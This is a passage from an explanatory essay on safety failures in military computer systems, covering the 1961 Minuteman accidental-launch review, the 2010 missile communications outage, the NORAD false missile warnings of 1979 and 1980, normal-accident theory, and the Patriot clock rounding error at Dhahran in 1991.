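and 15 hours allows 540,000 tries, which gives a chance of about 87%. The chance reaches one half after only about five hours, so "probably" was if anything an understatement.

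The engineers may have reached 15 hours by counting bits instead of tries. Half of all random tries fail on the first bit, a quarter on the second, and so on. A try therefore uses about two bits on average, and the rotor needs about 524,000 random bits to get 18 right in a row. If each bit takes a tenth of a second, the average wait is 14.6 hours.

The group proposed that a decoder should be unable to try another code for at least a minute after receiving a wrong one. A short code is safe only if the number of guesses is limited, which is why some cash machines keep the card after a few wrong PINs.

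| | A try every tenth of a second | A try every minute |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for a match | 7.3 hours | 182 days |
| Chance of a match within 15 hours | 87% | 0.3% |
| Chance of a match within 30 days | practically certain | 15% |

The last row matters because the group believed that a hardware failure in a silo could go undetected for a month. A one-minute delay makes the average wait 600 times longer, but a 15% chance of launching a nuclear missile is still far too high. The delay helps mainly by giving people time to find the trouble. The group also wanted the control center to display the rotor's position, so that a crew could see if it moved, and recommended putting no missile on alert without some monitor of this kind.

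All these figures apply only if random signals are already reaching the decoder, and the group gave no probability for that. The rotor needed a large current, but the engineers thought a failing power supply might well provide one. They also worried about the electronics just ahead of the decoder, where weak signals were enough and correctly timed pulses were already present. Noise in the cables outside would have had to reproduce a much longer message, which they considered long enough to be safe. They calculated the 15-hour figure on paper and suggested that Western Electric, which was already studying the system's failures, could test it. The figure was for a decoder in one silo, so it describes the accidental launch of one missile, not fifty.

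### Why the group distrusted tiny probabilities

The Air Force required the chance of an accidental launch to be extremely small over ten years, and it had specified an even smaller figure for at least one piece of equipment. Fletcher's group thought such figures had "very little meaning", because the chance that the analysts had missed the worst way the system could fail was much larger.

Suppose, for example, that engineers calculate a one in a trillion chance of an accidental launch in ten years. Suppose also that there is a one in a thousand chance that they have overlooked a way for the system to fail, and that if they have, it has a one in a hundred chance of causing a launch in that time. The possible oversight adds a risk of 1 in 100,000, which is ten million times the calculated figure. Engineers could noticeably reduce the total risk only by searching for overlooked failures, because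 improving the calculated figure to one in a quadrillion would barely change it.

AECL's estimate for the Therac-25, which put the chance of selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion, was open to the same objection, and the failures it left out did happen. The Minuteman's decoder is a milder example. A safety calculation based on one random code would have given a small probability, but it would have left out how often the device could try.

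The group also questioned the standard assumption in such calculations that separate events are independent, so that their probabilities can be multiplied. They argued that this assumption would be wrong for people who work in similar conditions, and noted that aircraft hijackings and attacks on police officers come in spurts. Twenty-five years later, Knight and Leveson found that it was also wrong for programs written by different people.

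Testing could not settle the question either. Running a system long enough to confirm a very low failure rate is impractical for ordinary software, and here the engineers had to rule out the unwanted launch of a nuclear weapon. They wrote that the only effective test of the system's safety against such a launch would be the finished force on alert, "600 poised missiles scattered about the north-central portions of the United States".

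The group had more practical complaints about the tests the Air Force was planning. At the test site in Seattle, the engineers were concentrating on making the system work and had no explicit plan for testing several aspects of its safety. The program at Vandenberg, in California, was supposed to certify that an inadvertent launch could not happen, but it was not clear how. The group observed that major accidents had happened most often during tests and exercises, when people had removed one or more of the safeguards. Testing the Minuteman was necessary, but it was also one of the most dangerous times for the missile, because it put electrical activity into all the vital parts of the launch system and bypassed some of the decoder's protection. The group thought the purpose of a test program should be to find the unexpected rather than to confirm a number.

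The Department of Defense's safety directive for nuclear weapons, issued in June 1960, was of limited help because it was written mainly for people handling warheads. A crew can learn a new procedure in days, but on the Minuteman machinery had taken over much of the work, and a major change to the machinery could take two years to test and get into the silos. The Air Force's developers had recognized that the directive was inadequate and set up their own safety criteria, which Fletcher's group called an improvement. But the developers were designing, testing and building the missile at the same time, and the Air Force wanted the first one ready by July 1962. Fletcher's group wrote that all the safety features it suggested could have gone into the design two or three years earlier.

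### The ratings and the remedies

The group compared the existing design with four proposals for changing it. Two of the proposals differed only in whether a missile could store two targets or six, and they share a row here. The ratings for accidental launch were:

| Design | Launch of one missile | Launch of the whole squadron |
|---|---|---|
| Minuteman as designed | unsatisfactory | marginal |
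| Boeing and Rand proposal | unsatisfactory | marginal |
| Fourth option from the contractor STL | unsatisfactory | marginal |
| Separate enabling system, with two or six targets | satisfactory | satisfactory |

These ratings are judgments rather than measurements, and the engineers used three broad grades because they did not think finer ones would mean much. The Boeing and Rand proposal and STL's fourth option would have given commanders a wider choice of missiles and targets but added little protection against an accident. Only a separate system for enabling the missiles improved both accident ratings.

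This system was an interlock. Until a crew enabled the missile, a switch in each silo would block the signals that lit the first-stage rocket and opened the silo door, whatever the launch circuits did. The enabling signal and the launch command would travel through different networks, so they would not share a decoder or a code. The Therac-20's beam circuits were similarly independent.

The group had first considered a simpler plan to station one or more people in a protected room beside every silo to operate the switch by hand. The Air Force's developers estimated that staffing 600 silos around the clock would double the cost of operating the missiles over five years. They also argued that engineers would get careless about the rest of the system if they knew a person was guarding each missile. Fletcher's group considered this second objection weak and regarded it as a matter of training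 and procedure. But Borger's experience with the Therac-20 suggests the developers had a point, since a good interlock had hidden a fault in its software.

The compromise was to put ten enabling switches in each control center, one for each of its silos. The control center would send a continuous tone to each silo to keep its missile disabled, and when the tone stopped, the missile would become enabled. A broken cable would therefore remove the interlock. The designers chose this arrangement because under the opposite one, a single explosion that cut the cables near a control center would have put ten missiles out of action.

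Engineers can build a relief valve or a railway signal to fail safely because everyone agrees which state is safe. The Minuteman had to stay in place for years but launch within minutes of a nuclear attack, and each added protection against an accidental launch could make a deliberate one less certain. The group acknowledged this conflict, remarking that the surest protection against unwanted launch was to have no missiles. The group's interlock was weaker than the Therac-20's, but a broken cable would not by itself launch a missile. It would only remove the extra protection, leaving the missile as safe as it had been in the original design.

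The group also recommended permanent teams of devil's advocates, a study of how improbable events come about, and more realistic estimates of failure rates. It noted in passing that its members had found a "dangerous defect" in the system for alerting the Air Force's bombers, which they had not been asked to examine, and that the Air Force was presumably correcting the defect.

By December 1961 the Air Force's correspondence referred to a "Fletcher Committee Program Change", so it had not ignored the recommendations. Enabling and launching are still separate steps. Crews of today's Minuteman III send the missiles an enabling code before the launch command, and two control centers normally have to vote to launch.

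John Rubel, who described these events in a memoir, took part in them as a research official at the Pentagon. The files on Fletcher's group list a memorandum about the Minuteman that Rubel signed in November 1960. A month later, someone attached it to a paper on features of the missile "of concern" to the Department of Defense. Eric Schlosser, a journalist, later wrote about the events in a long history of nuclear accidents that also makes a political argument. In a review of the book, Blair (2014) quotes Schlosser's claim that suppression of the truth let a small elite wield "tremendous, largely unchecked power".

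Fletcher's report gives that argument some support, since the public did not learn in 1961 that experts had rated a nuclear missile's protection against accidental launch as unsatisfactory. But the argument goes well beyond the report, which also shows that officials asked outsiders for criticism and got it. According to the report, the Air Force's own developers had already found some of the problems. The report does not describe a near miss. The first missile was still ten months from being ready for use, so a claim that stray current almost launched a working squadron would need other evidence.

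### Fifty missiles out of contact

The shared cables caused serious trouble in 2010, although no missiles launched. Early on Saturday 23 October, the control centers of a squadron at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with all 50 of their missiles for about 45 minutes. The squadron was one-ninth of the country's land-based nuclear missile force.

Control centers regularly query the missiles electronically to check their condition, taking turns because they share a network. According to an Air Force spokesman, Lieutenant Colonel John Thomas, one center apparently transmitted in the wrong time slot (Cronk, 2010, *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say*). The queries got out of step and blocked each other. Thomas compared this to 50 people trying to talk at once on the same walkie-talkie frequency, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The crews diagnosed the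 problem, gave one center control of all the missiles, and soon had all but one of the centers back in the network.

Early news reports blamed a power failure, which the Air Force denied. The Air Force first suspected a piece of hardware, although Thomas told reporters that the problem could be the part itself, its installation, or the way the system had queried it (Taipei Times, 2010). *Missteps plague U.S. nuclear missile force* (Burns, 2013) describes the investigators' report of 15 November 2010, which traced the fault to a replacement circuit card in one of the computers. The card was an eighth of an inch short of being fully seated in its slot, which jammed communications between the missiles and all five centers.

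The same thing had happened in 1998, and the Air Force had never acted on some of the recommendations made then. One was to lay a straightedge across the tops of the cards after replacing any of them, to check that none was sticking up. The investigators believed this might have prevented the 2010 incident.

A badly seated card is a maintenance error, not a design fault, and the official explanation gives no sign of a programming error. But the design let one card cut off fifty missiles. A network better able to silence a center that transmitted out of turn would have confined the trouble to that center. The 1961 group had worried about this kind of dependence, warning that the possible failures were almost impossible to analyze because so many functions shared the same cables.

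Officials and critics disagreed about how serious the incident was. A Pentagon spokesman told the Associated Press (2010) that it was "not a significant disruption". The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage* (2010) quoted another official, unnamed, who called it "not insignificant" but "not catastrophic". Officials insisted that the missiles could not have launched by accident, and that an aircraft with its own launch equipment could have fired them if the president had ordered it. They considered the incident important enough to inform President Obama.

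John Noonan, a former missile officer at the same base, called the incident "a big deal, no matter what the Administration says". Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that he had seen a crew lose contact with a single missile three or four times in 300 shifts of 24 hours. Page van der Linden, in Arms Control Wonk's *Out of Control* (2010), also thought that officials were too quick to dismiss the incident, especially after other mistakes with nuclear weapons in the preceding years. She expected it to become an argument in the Senate's debate over New START, an arms-control treaty with Russia, and Noonan did link it to the treaty. Both sides therefore had political reasons to describe it as they did.

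They were also partly talking about different things. The officials have the better case on the danger of an accidental launch, because a missile needs a valid command to launch and a jammed network makes it harder for any command to get through. But the crews had also lost the alarms that warn of intruders at a silo or tampering with a warhead. The backup aircraft could have fired the missiles but did not replace those alarms, and security forces needed several hours to inspect all 50 sites. During that time the Air Force knew less about the condition of 50 nuclear weapons than it is supposed to, which was Noonan's complaint.

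### Nuclear software now

The Air Force's Manual 91-119 now sets out criteria for designing and evaluating software that can affect nuclear weapons. The most critical programs must go through a *nuclear safety cross-check analysis*, in which people independent of the developers analyze and test the program. They check whether it does its job and whether anything in it could contribute to an accident with a nuclear weapon, such as an unintended launch.

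Fletcher's group recommended something close to this when it asked for a strong technical team to keep looking for ways the system could fail. Independent analysts have no design of their own to defend, and they may think of failures the developers missed. But they can look only for failures they think of, so a clean result doesn't measure how rare an accident will be.

They will soon have much more software to examine. The Air Force plans to replace the Minuteman III with a new missile, the Sentinel, along with its silos and control centers, at an estimated cost of at least $141 billion. *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Modernization Faces Critical Risks and Opportunities* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that Sentinel depends heavily on software and that its development was still going more slowly than expected. More than five years after full development began,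 the Air Force and its contractor, Northrop Grumman, had not settled the software's design or how to measure its progress, and they were making a new delivery schedule. Program officials were concerned that the contractor might not finish in time.

GAO gave March 2028 as the date of the first flight, about four years later than originally planned. The Air Force replied that the program had made great progress since GAO did its work, and that the missile could fly in 2027, Stars and Stripes (2026) reported. By September the Air Force was planning a flight in June 2027, according to Defense Daily's *Design for Ground Support of Sentinel 'Has Really Turned the Corner'*. Northrop Grumman had assembled a complete missile, and a design review had found the missile's design and hardware testing good enough for a flight in 2027. This is progress on the missile, but it doesn't answer GAO's concern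 about software, because a single flight from a test pad would leave much of the software untested.

GAO expects that the delays may require the Air Force to keep the Minuteman III in service until 2050, fourteen years longer than planned. Its parts are already so scarce that the Air Force has to ration them carefully for test flights.

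## The false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980

A Minuteman crew launches only on orders, and in a surprise attack the president would have to base those orders on a warning that began with computers. On 9 November 1979, and again on 3 and 6 June 1980, the computers falsely showed large Soviet attacks. They could only display numbers, not fire missiles, but some military units had standing instructions to act on those numbers within minutes.

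Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the June alerts, and their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), explains how the warning system worked. Satellites detected the heat of a missile's engine shortly after launch, and radars detected the missile itself some minutes later. Something that causes a false reading in a heat sensor is unlikely to cause one in a radar, so each kind of sensor was a check on the other. The data went to NORAD, the joint air defense command of the United States and Canada, inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. NORAD's computers analyzed the data and sent the results to three other command posts: the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the nuclear bombers; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and the Pentagon's backup post in Maryland. The satellites and a radar for detecting submarine-launched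 missiles also sent data directly to all four posts.

When something looked suspicious, the duty officers at the posts conferred. The lowest level of conference, a missile display conference, was routine. In 1979 there were 1,544 for events that were not threatening and 78 more to evaluate possible threats. A threat assessment conference brought in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and there were four in 1979 and the first half of 1980. The highest level, a missile attack conference, would have included the president, and nobody had ever called one. There was little time to confer, because a missile from the Soviet Union would arrive in about 30 minutes and one from a submarine could arrive much sooner.

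### Test data on the live screens

In 1979 NORAD was still bringing a new computer system, the 427M, into service. According to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), the system had 84 computers and more than 10 million program instructions, and it was years behind schedule. NORAD tested new software for it on the same computers that gave missile warnings. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) describes a briefing in which NORAD officials told Senator Hart that they had seen this problem and asked for a separate test computer, but did not get the money.

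The test on 9 November simulated a mass attack. Some of the simulated data got into the live system, which automatically sent it to the other command posts, as it would a real warning. By the National Security Archive's count, the screens showed 1,400 missiles, more than 200 of them from submarines.

Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that something was wrong. The satellites were working normally but had detected no launches, and the radars had detected no missiles from submarines. The officers judged the warning false in less than six minutes. These times come from Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation for President Carter, which Odom (1979) forwarded in the White House memorandum *NORAD False Alarm*. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, but it counts up to NORAD's formal assessment that there was no attack. By then ten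 fighters had taken off, and so had the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he was not aboard.

The attack data came from software that was testing the 427M at the time. The State Department told American allies that the system had mistakenly transmitted part of a test tape and that no operator had made an error. Early press reports blamed a technician for loading the wrong tape, and many later accounts repeat this, which the Archive calls a distortion. There probably was a tape, but it was the right one for the test, and whatever should have kept the test apart from the live displays failed. Brown told Carter that nobody had activated any nuclear-armed aircraft, although the Union of Concerned Scientists says that nuclear bomber crews boarded their planes that day.

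It is still unclear how the data got across. NORAD's investigators spent four months on the question, concentrating on a device called the Message Generator Recorder, but could not reproduce the failure. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both, but said that stringent safeguards now ruled out a repetition.

Brown had already told Carter that a recurrence was no longer possible, because NORAD had forbidden anyone to connect the test computer to the main system without warning everybody concerned. Less than four months later, test data passed for real data on two successive days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes both cases. On 5 March, the computer at a new radar site that was not yet in operation treated a simulated target as real. On 6 March, an operator at a satellite station in Australia put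 a switch in the wrong position and sent out test data as real. A general was monitoring each test, and the staff recognized both errors immediately, so the new precautions limited the consequences, although they did not keep the test data out.

The more reliable remedy was the separate test computer that NORAD had originally requested. NORAD got a full test facility outside the mountain, which opened in September 1980 and cost $16 million.

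### The alerts of June 1980

The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another report from Brown to Carter, gives the best timeline of the June alerts. The trouble started on 28 May, when SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. The only response was to begin a technical investigation. Six days later, at 2:26 a.m. Washington time, it happened again and lasted much longer.

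| Minutes after the first false display | Events of 3 June |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows 2 missiles from submarines, and seconds later 200 |
| Less than 2 | SAC orders its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 missiles from the Soviet Union |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles, and the duty officer calls a missile display conference |
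| Shortly afterwards | The Pentagon's screen shows 220 more, all of which have supposedly already landed; the duty officer moves up to a threat assessment conference |
| 32 | The conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

*Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987) reports that about 100 B-52 crews started their engines. Their commander soon told them to shut the engines down but stay in the aircraft, and they returned to their barracks when the alert ended. The president's command aircraft taxied into position for takeoff and waited, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980), Carter's national security adviser, sent to the Pentagon. The Pacific Command's equivalent aircraft took off in Hawaii. Borning writes that the alert lasted three minutes and 12 seconds, but the Pentagon's and NORAD's chronologies both put it at about half an hour.

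The best-known story about these alerts may be about the June 1980 alarm. Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, writes in his memoir that William Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called again to say that there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning the president when Odom called a third time and said that the other warning systems had detected nothing. The Archive's 2012 account dates these calls to 9 November 1979, but that alarm was over in minutes. The June alarm came in the middle of the night, lasted long enough for three calls, and involved similar numbers of missiles. Odom also said of the June conference call that he had "monitored the call last night".

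NORAD then tried to find the fault by running its computers in the same configuration as on 3 June. Its programmers had also installed a software trap to recognize and stop the error. On the afternoon of 6 June the error came back, and the trap did not stop it. SAC's screen showed 2,000 missiles, and the bomber crews started their engines again. This time NORAD said at once that it had no confidence in the displays, and SAC ended its alert after 17 minutes. NORAD stopped using the suspect equipment and switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software.

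### A worn-out chip and a badly designed message

The numbers came from a minicomputer that only put NORAD's results into messages and sent them to the other command posts. When there was nothing to report, it kept sending messages so that each post could tell that its line to NORAD was working. These line checks had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A 46-cent chip in the minicomputer began to fail and randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s. When 000 became 200, the receiving computers read it as 200 missiles.

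In the usual binary code for digits, 0 is 0000 and 2 is 0010, so one wrong bit can change a count of zero missiles to two. Engineers had known for decades how to detect such errors, but Borning notes that NORAD used none of the standard methods on these messages. The simplest is a *parity bit*, an extra bit that the sender sets so that the message contains an even number of ones. If one bit changes in transit, the number of ones becomes odd, and the receiver can detect the error. If two bits change, the number stays even and the error goes undetected.

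A *cyclic redundancy check*, which NORAD added after the alerts, is stronger. The sender treats the whole message as one long number, divides it by a fixed number and attaches the remainder. The receiver repeats the division and rejects the message if the remainders differ. Real systems use a special binary form of division, but ordinary division by 97 is enough to show the idea. The correct count is zero, which leaves a remainder of 0:

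| False count | Wrong bits | One parity bit for the whole count | Remainder after dividing by 97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | detects the error | 2 |
| 200 | 1 | detects the error | 6 |
| 220 | 2 | misses the error | 26 |
| 2,020 | 2 | misses the error | 80 |

None of the remainders is 0, so the receiver would have rejected all four counts. The check works only if the sender calculates the remainder before the message reaches the part that fails. If the faulty minicomputer had calculated it from a count that was already wrong, the message would have passed the check. NORAD therefore also added programs that followed each message throughout its preparation and compared the output with the input.

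The chip's breakdown was a hardware failure in one part at one time, but the missing check was a design fault present in every message since the system began operating. A second design fault was the decision to test the lines with messages that were in effect attack warnings with the numbers left blank. A third was that NORAD could not see what it was sending. Its own screens got their data by a different route and stayed clear on 3 June, so when SAC called to ask about the missiles, NORAD's officers did not know what SAC was seeing. NORAD changed the line checks to a format with no field for the number of missiles, and installed a display of its outgoing messages and an alarm that sounded if a real warning went out.

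It isn't certain that the chip was at fault. Ford Aerospace, one of the contractors, concluded that it was, and four separate analyses ruled out tarnish on its pins as the reason. But in July Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to reproduce the suspect circuit's failure in tests. Replacing the chip would not have fixed the design faults, because anything else that changed a bit in that minicomputer would have produced the same false attack.

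Bowsher (1985), head of the GAO, told Congress in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* that repairing the chip, the test procedures and the test facilities had cost more than $16 million. Nearly all of that went on the test facility, which was meant to prevent another false warning like the one on 9 November 1979, though the total is often compared with the chip's price of 46 cents. He also reported that false events had not stopped.

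### What stopped the alarms

Officers at the command posts doubted the June warnings almost from the start because the sensors that reported to them directly had detected nothing, the numbers on their displays changed in ways that no real attack would produce, and different posts were shown different attacks, which could not all be real. In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) told Carter that the right people had recognized the error within two or three minutes.

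The last two clues were a matter of luck, because they depended on the chip failing at random. In November 1979 the same simulated attack had appeared at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon, and its designers had presumably made it realistic. Comparing screens would have seemed to confirm the attack. The direct reports from the sensors were the only check that worked both times. They did not pass through the computers that had failed, so they were independent of the fault, as the Therac-20's beam circuits were.

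Sensors can be wrong too. In October 1960 a new radar in Greenland picked up the rising moon, and the warning system reported a massive missile attack with 99.9% certainty. Borning points out that nobody had considered the moon when specifying how the system should behave.

SAC's bomber crews started their engines even though the officers doubted the warnings, because SAC's rules required the duty officer to alert the crews at any indication of an attack. Brown defended this. In the 1950s and 1960s some bombers had always been in the air, but now they were all on the ground, where missiles from a submarine could destroy them within minutes. Starting the engines was also easy to reverse. *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980) records that after the June alerts SAC changed the rule so that it would normally wait for NORAD to express confidence in a warning, or for direct data from the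 sensors. The new rule made false alarms less disruptive but would delay the crews somewhat in a real attack, much as each of the Minuteman's safeguards made a deliberate launch slightly less certain.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because people evaluated the data at every step and only people could order action. Most reviewers, including Borning, agreed. Bowsher told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions", which is compatible with the senators' conclusion if a premature reaction means launching aircraft. However, the senators were worried about some confusion at the command posts after everyone had agreed that the data were false. The senators asked whether the officers could have recognized a real attack if it had begun during that confusion.

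### Are such accidents inevitable?

Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems are bound to have accidents, however careful their operators are. Such systems have *interactive complexity*, which means that their parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot understand in time. They also have *tight coupling*, which means that one step follows another so quickly and with so little slack that nobody can stop a failure from spreading. Small failures in these systems will eventually combine in a way that no one foresaw. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, not because they happen often.

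Perrow argues that safety devices do not necessarily help, because they add parts and therefore new interactions. An organization also cannot fully combine central control, which keeps everyone's actions coordinated, with local control, which lets the people on the spot react quickly.

Researchers including Todd La Porte and Karl Weick replied that some organizations run hazardous systems for long periods with hardly any serious accidents. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) summarizes what these *high-reliability organizations* have in common. They put safety first, build in redundancy, train constantly, often with simulations, and encourage people to watch for trouble. They escape Perrow's dilemma by centralizing goals and culture while letting operators make decisions.

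Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, tested both theories on the American nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The arsenal seemed to support the high-reliability school, since it had ample money, strict discipline and many layers of protection, and no accidental war had occurred. Sagan examined incident records, including those of false warnings during the Cuban missile crisis and the alerts of 1979 and 1980, and found many more dangerous failures than the safety record suggested. He concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better. He added a political argument that organizations learn poorly from accidents because they have reasons to protect themselves. Officials blamed a cheap chip or a man with the wrong tape, which drew attention away from how they had designed and managed the system.

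The June alerts illustrate Perrow's argument well. NORAD sent the messages that caused the false alarm as a safety measure, to make sure that a real warning would get through. According to Hart and Goldwater, the Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference partly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew that there was no threat. But the Pacific Command's procedures required its command aircraft to launch when such a conference met, so the call put another aircraft in the air. Fletcher's group had warned in 1961 that accidents tend to happen during tests, and the second alert occurred while NORAD was looking for the cause of the first.

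Borning extends the idea of tight coupling to both superpowers. Soviet forces could have seen American bombers preparing to take off and raised their own alert, which the Americans would then have seen. The Pentagon detected no such response in June, but its officials would not rule out that another false alarm could start a chain reaction. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had already complained to Carter about the November alert.

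On the other side, GAO called the November and June failures preventable. A standard error check and a separate test computer were available and would have prevented them. The failures therefore look more like ordinary bad engineering, which a better organization would have corrected, than the unavoidable product of complexity. Several trained crews also reached the right conclusion from independent data within minutes, as the high-reliability school would expect. And the organization learned something from November, since in June no fighters took off and the president's aircraft stayed on the ground.

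The evidence about learning is mixed, however. NORAD had asked for the test computer before the November alert but got it only afterwards. Brown told Carter in November that the system was fundamentally sound, and seven months later that the new incidents had further weakened his confidence in it. The officers also showed good judgment at a time when they had no particular reason to expect an attack. Relations with Moscow were bad in June 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but there was no military confrontation. Sagan argued that officers might have been jumpier in a crisis, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same moment, though it is impossible to tell from these alerts whether he was right.

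The two theories are more compatible than they seem. Williams and Yampolskiy describe an attempt by Shrivastava and colleagues to reconcile them, which starts from the observation that an accident can be inevitable in the long run but irrelevant if the long run is longer than the life of the system. A chance of 1 in 10,000 a year adds up to about 0.5% over 50 years, while 1 in 100 a year adds up to about 39%. The disagreement is then about the rate, and about whether it rises as people get used to success and start to cut corners. History puts only a weak limit on the rate. By the formula for failure-free testing, the 77 years without an accidental nuclear war since the first Soviet nuclear test rule out, at 99% confidence, only an average of more than about one such war every 17 years.

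Williams and Yampolskiy argue that giving AI components a larger role makes a system harder for operators to understand, and so makes normal accidents more likely. They infer this from Perrow's theory and do not measure it. Borning had a similar worry in 1987 about software that merges many sensors' reports into a single picture, because it leaves people less time and less raw data to check the result. In June 1980 the officers at SAC could see the sensors' own reports next to the false count. If a program had combined the two before anyone saw them, the officers would have had to rely on it to detect the contradiction.

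## The Patriot battery at Dhahran, 1991

On 25 February 1991, in the last days of the Gulf War, the computer of an American Patriot battery lost track of an incoming Iraqi missile, a version of the Soviet Scud. The missile hit a barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. No other attack in the war killed as many Americans. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*, the attack also wounded 97 people, and no battery fired at the missile.

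The battery was part of the Patriot system, which the Army had bought from the American company Raytheon to shoot down aircraft and later adapted to shoot down missiles. Iraq fired the missile to kill people, and a software fault kept Patriot from defending against it, so the software did not cause the deaths in the way the Therac-25's did.

### How the radar knows where to look

GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation of the incident for Congress, describes how the system picks out a missile:

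1. The radar searches the sky until it detects something that could be a Scud.
2. The computer takes the object's speed and direction and the time of the last detection, and predicts where the object will be when the radar next looks.
3. It marks out a small region around that point, called the *range gate*, and ignores everything outside it.
4. If the object appears inside the gate, the computer treats it as a Scud and keeps tracking it. If it is also within firing range, the battery fires.

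The gate reduces the load on a computer designed in the 1970s and filters out irrelevant echoes, but it is useful only if the prediction is accurate. The computer predicts how far the missile will travel by multiplying its speed by the elapsed time. At 2,000 meters per second, a timing error of a hundredth of a second shifts the gate 20 meters.

Patriot's clock kept an exact, whole-number count of tenths of a second from when the computer started. To use this count in the prediction, the program had to multiply it by 0.1 to convert it to seconds, but the computer could not store 0.1 exactly.

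### One tenth in binary

A binary fraction is a sum of halves, quarters, eighths, sixteenths and so on. No finite sum of these equals one tenth, just as no finite string of decimal digits equals one third. In binary, one tenth is 0.000110011001100..., with the pattern 0011 repeating forever. Patriot's registers, which hold numbers during a calculation, were 24 bits long, and they left room for 23 digits after the point:

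0.00011001100110011001100

This equals 838,860/8,388,608, or about 0.0999999046. It is too small by about 0.000000095, or roughly one part in a million. The computer lost that much every time it counted a tenth of a second, and 100 hours contain 3,600,000 tenths:

3,600,000 × 0.00000009537 = 0.3433 seconds

GAO calculated that this would shift the range gate by 20% after 8 hours and by 50% after 20 hours. The last column below is based on these two figures, which imply a gate about 275 meters long.

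| Hours since the last restart | Error in the time (seconds) | Shift of the gate (meters) | Shift as a share of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

When the range gate has shifted by 50%, a missile that should be in the middle of the gate is at its edge. Army officials told GAO that Patriot would not track a Scud beyond that point. Alpha Battery, at Dhahran, had been running for more than 100 hours.

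The distances in GAO's table do not match the speed in its text. The text gives the Scud's speed as about 3,750 miles per hour, or 1,676 meters per second, which would produce a shift of 575 meters after 100 hours. The table lists 687 meters, which implies a speed of about 2,000 meters per second. *Operation Desert Storm* (Davis, 1992), testimony by another GAO official two months later, probably explains the difference. Iraq had modified its Scuds to fly farther, and the modified missile, the Al-Hussein, travelled at 6,500 to 7,200 feet per second, which gives a shift of 680 to 753 meters. The speed in GAO's text is within the range Davis gives for the slower Soviet missiles that Patriot's designers expected. At either speed, the gate was several hundred meters from the Scud.

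### A correction in some places but not others

This arithmetic does not fully explain the failure, because the prediction depends on the time between two radar detections, not on how long the computer has been running. After 100 hours, both times are about a third of a second too low, so subtracting one from the other should cancel almost all of the error. If the clock is slow by one part in a million, a one-second interval is wrong by only a millionth of a second, in which a Scud travels 2 millimeters.

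Skeel (1992), a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, explained in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* why the clock errors did not cancel when the computer subtracted one detection time from another. He had worked out the 24-bit value of 0.1 from the errors GAO published, and then made further inquiries. Programmers had written the software in assembly language (instructions close to the machine's own) about 20 years earlier. When the Army sent Patriot to the Gulf, they modified the software several times to deal with fast missiles. At least one change added a more accurate routine for converting the clock's count, but the programmers did not put it in all of the places that needed it, which numbered about half a dozen. The computer could therefore convert one detection time with the new routine and subtract another converted with the old one.

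Suppose that two detections are one second apart, after 100 hours of running:

| Conversion of the earlier time | Conversion of the later time | Calculated interval (seconds) | Error in the Scud's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| old | old | 0.999999 | 2 millimeters |
| new | new | 1.000000 | practically none |
| old | new | 1.343323 | 687 meters |

The program would have worked if it had used either the old conversion or the new one throughout. The rounding error had been in the code for two decades, and it became dangerous when somebody corrected it in some places but not others. Skeel does not say who told him this, but some such explanation is needed, because a consistent clock error could not have moved the gate so far.

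The fault would also have mattered much less in the job the Army bought Patriot for. The Army expected to use it in Europe against aircraft flying at up to about twice the speed of sound, and to move each battery after a few hours so the enemy could not find it. After four hours, even the mixed conversion would have moved the gate only about 9 meters for such an aircraft. In the Gulf, the missiles were about three times as fast and the batteries stayed in one place for weeks.

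Ordinary testing could easily have missed the fault for the same reason. Even in a thousand eight-hour test runs, the gate would never have moved far enough for the system to lose a Scud. A single 24-hour run would have been more informative. The Army ran an endurance test only after the accident.

### A warning without a number

The Army received a warning two weeks before the attack. Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and American commanders had decided not to attach external ones because they feared the recorders might shut the system down unexpectedly. Israeli commanders did attach them, and their data showed the gate moving.

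| February 1991 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 | The Army's Patriot Project Office in Alabama receives the Israeli data, which show a 20% shift after 8 hours |
| 16 | The office releases corrected software |
| 21 | The office tells Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, and that new software is coming |
| 23 | The software leaves an air base in the United States |
| 24 | The software reaches Riyadh, the Saudi capital |
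| 25 | The Scud hits the barracks |
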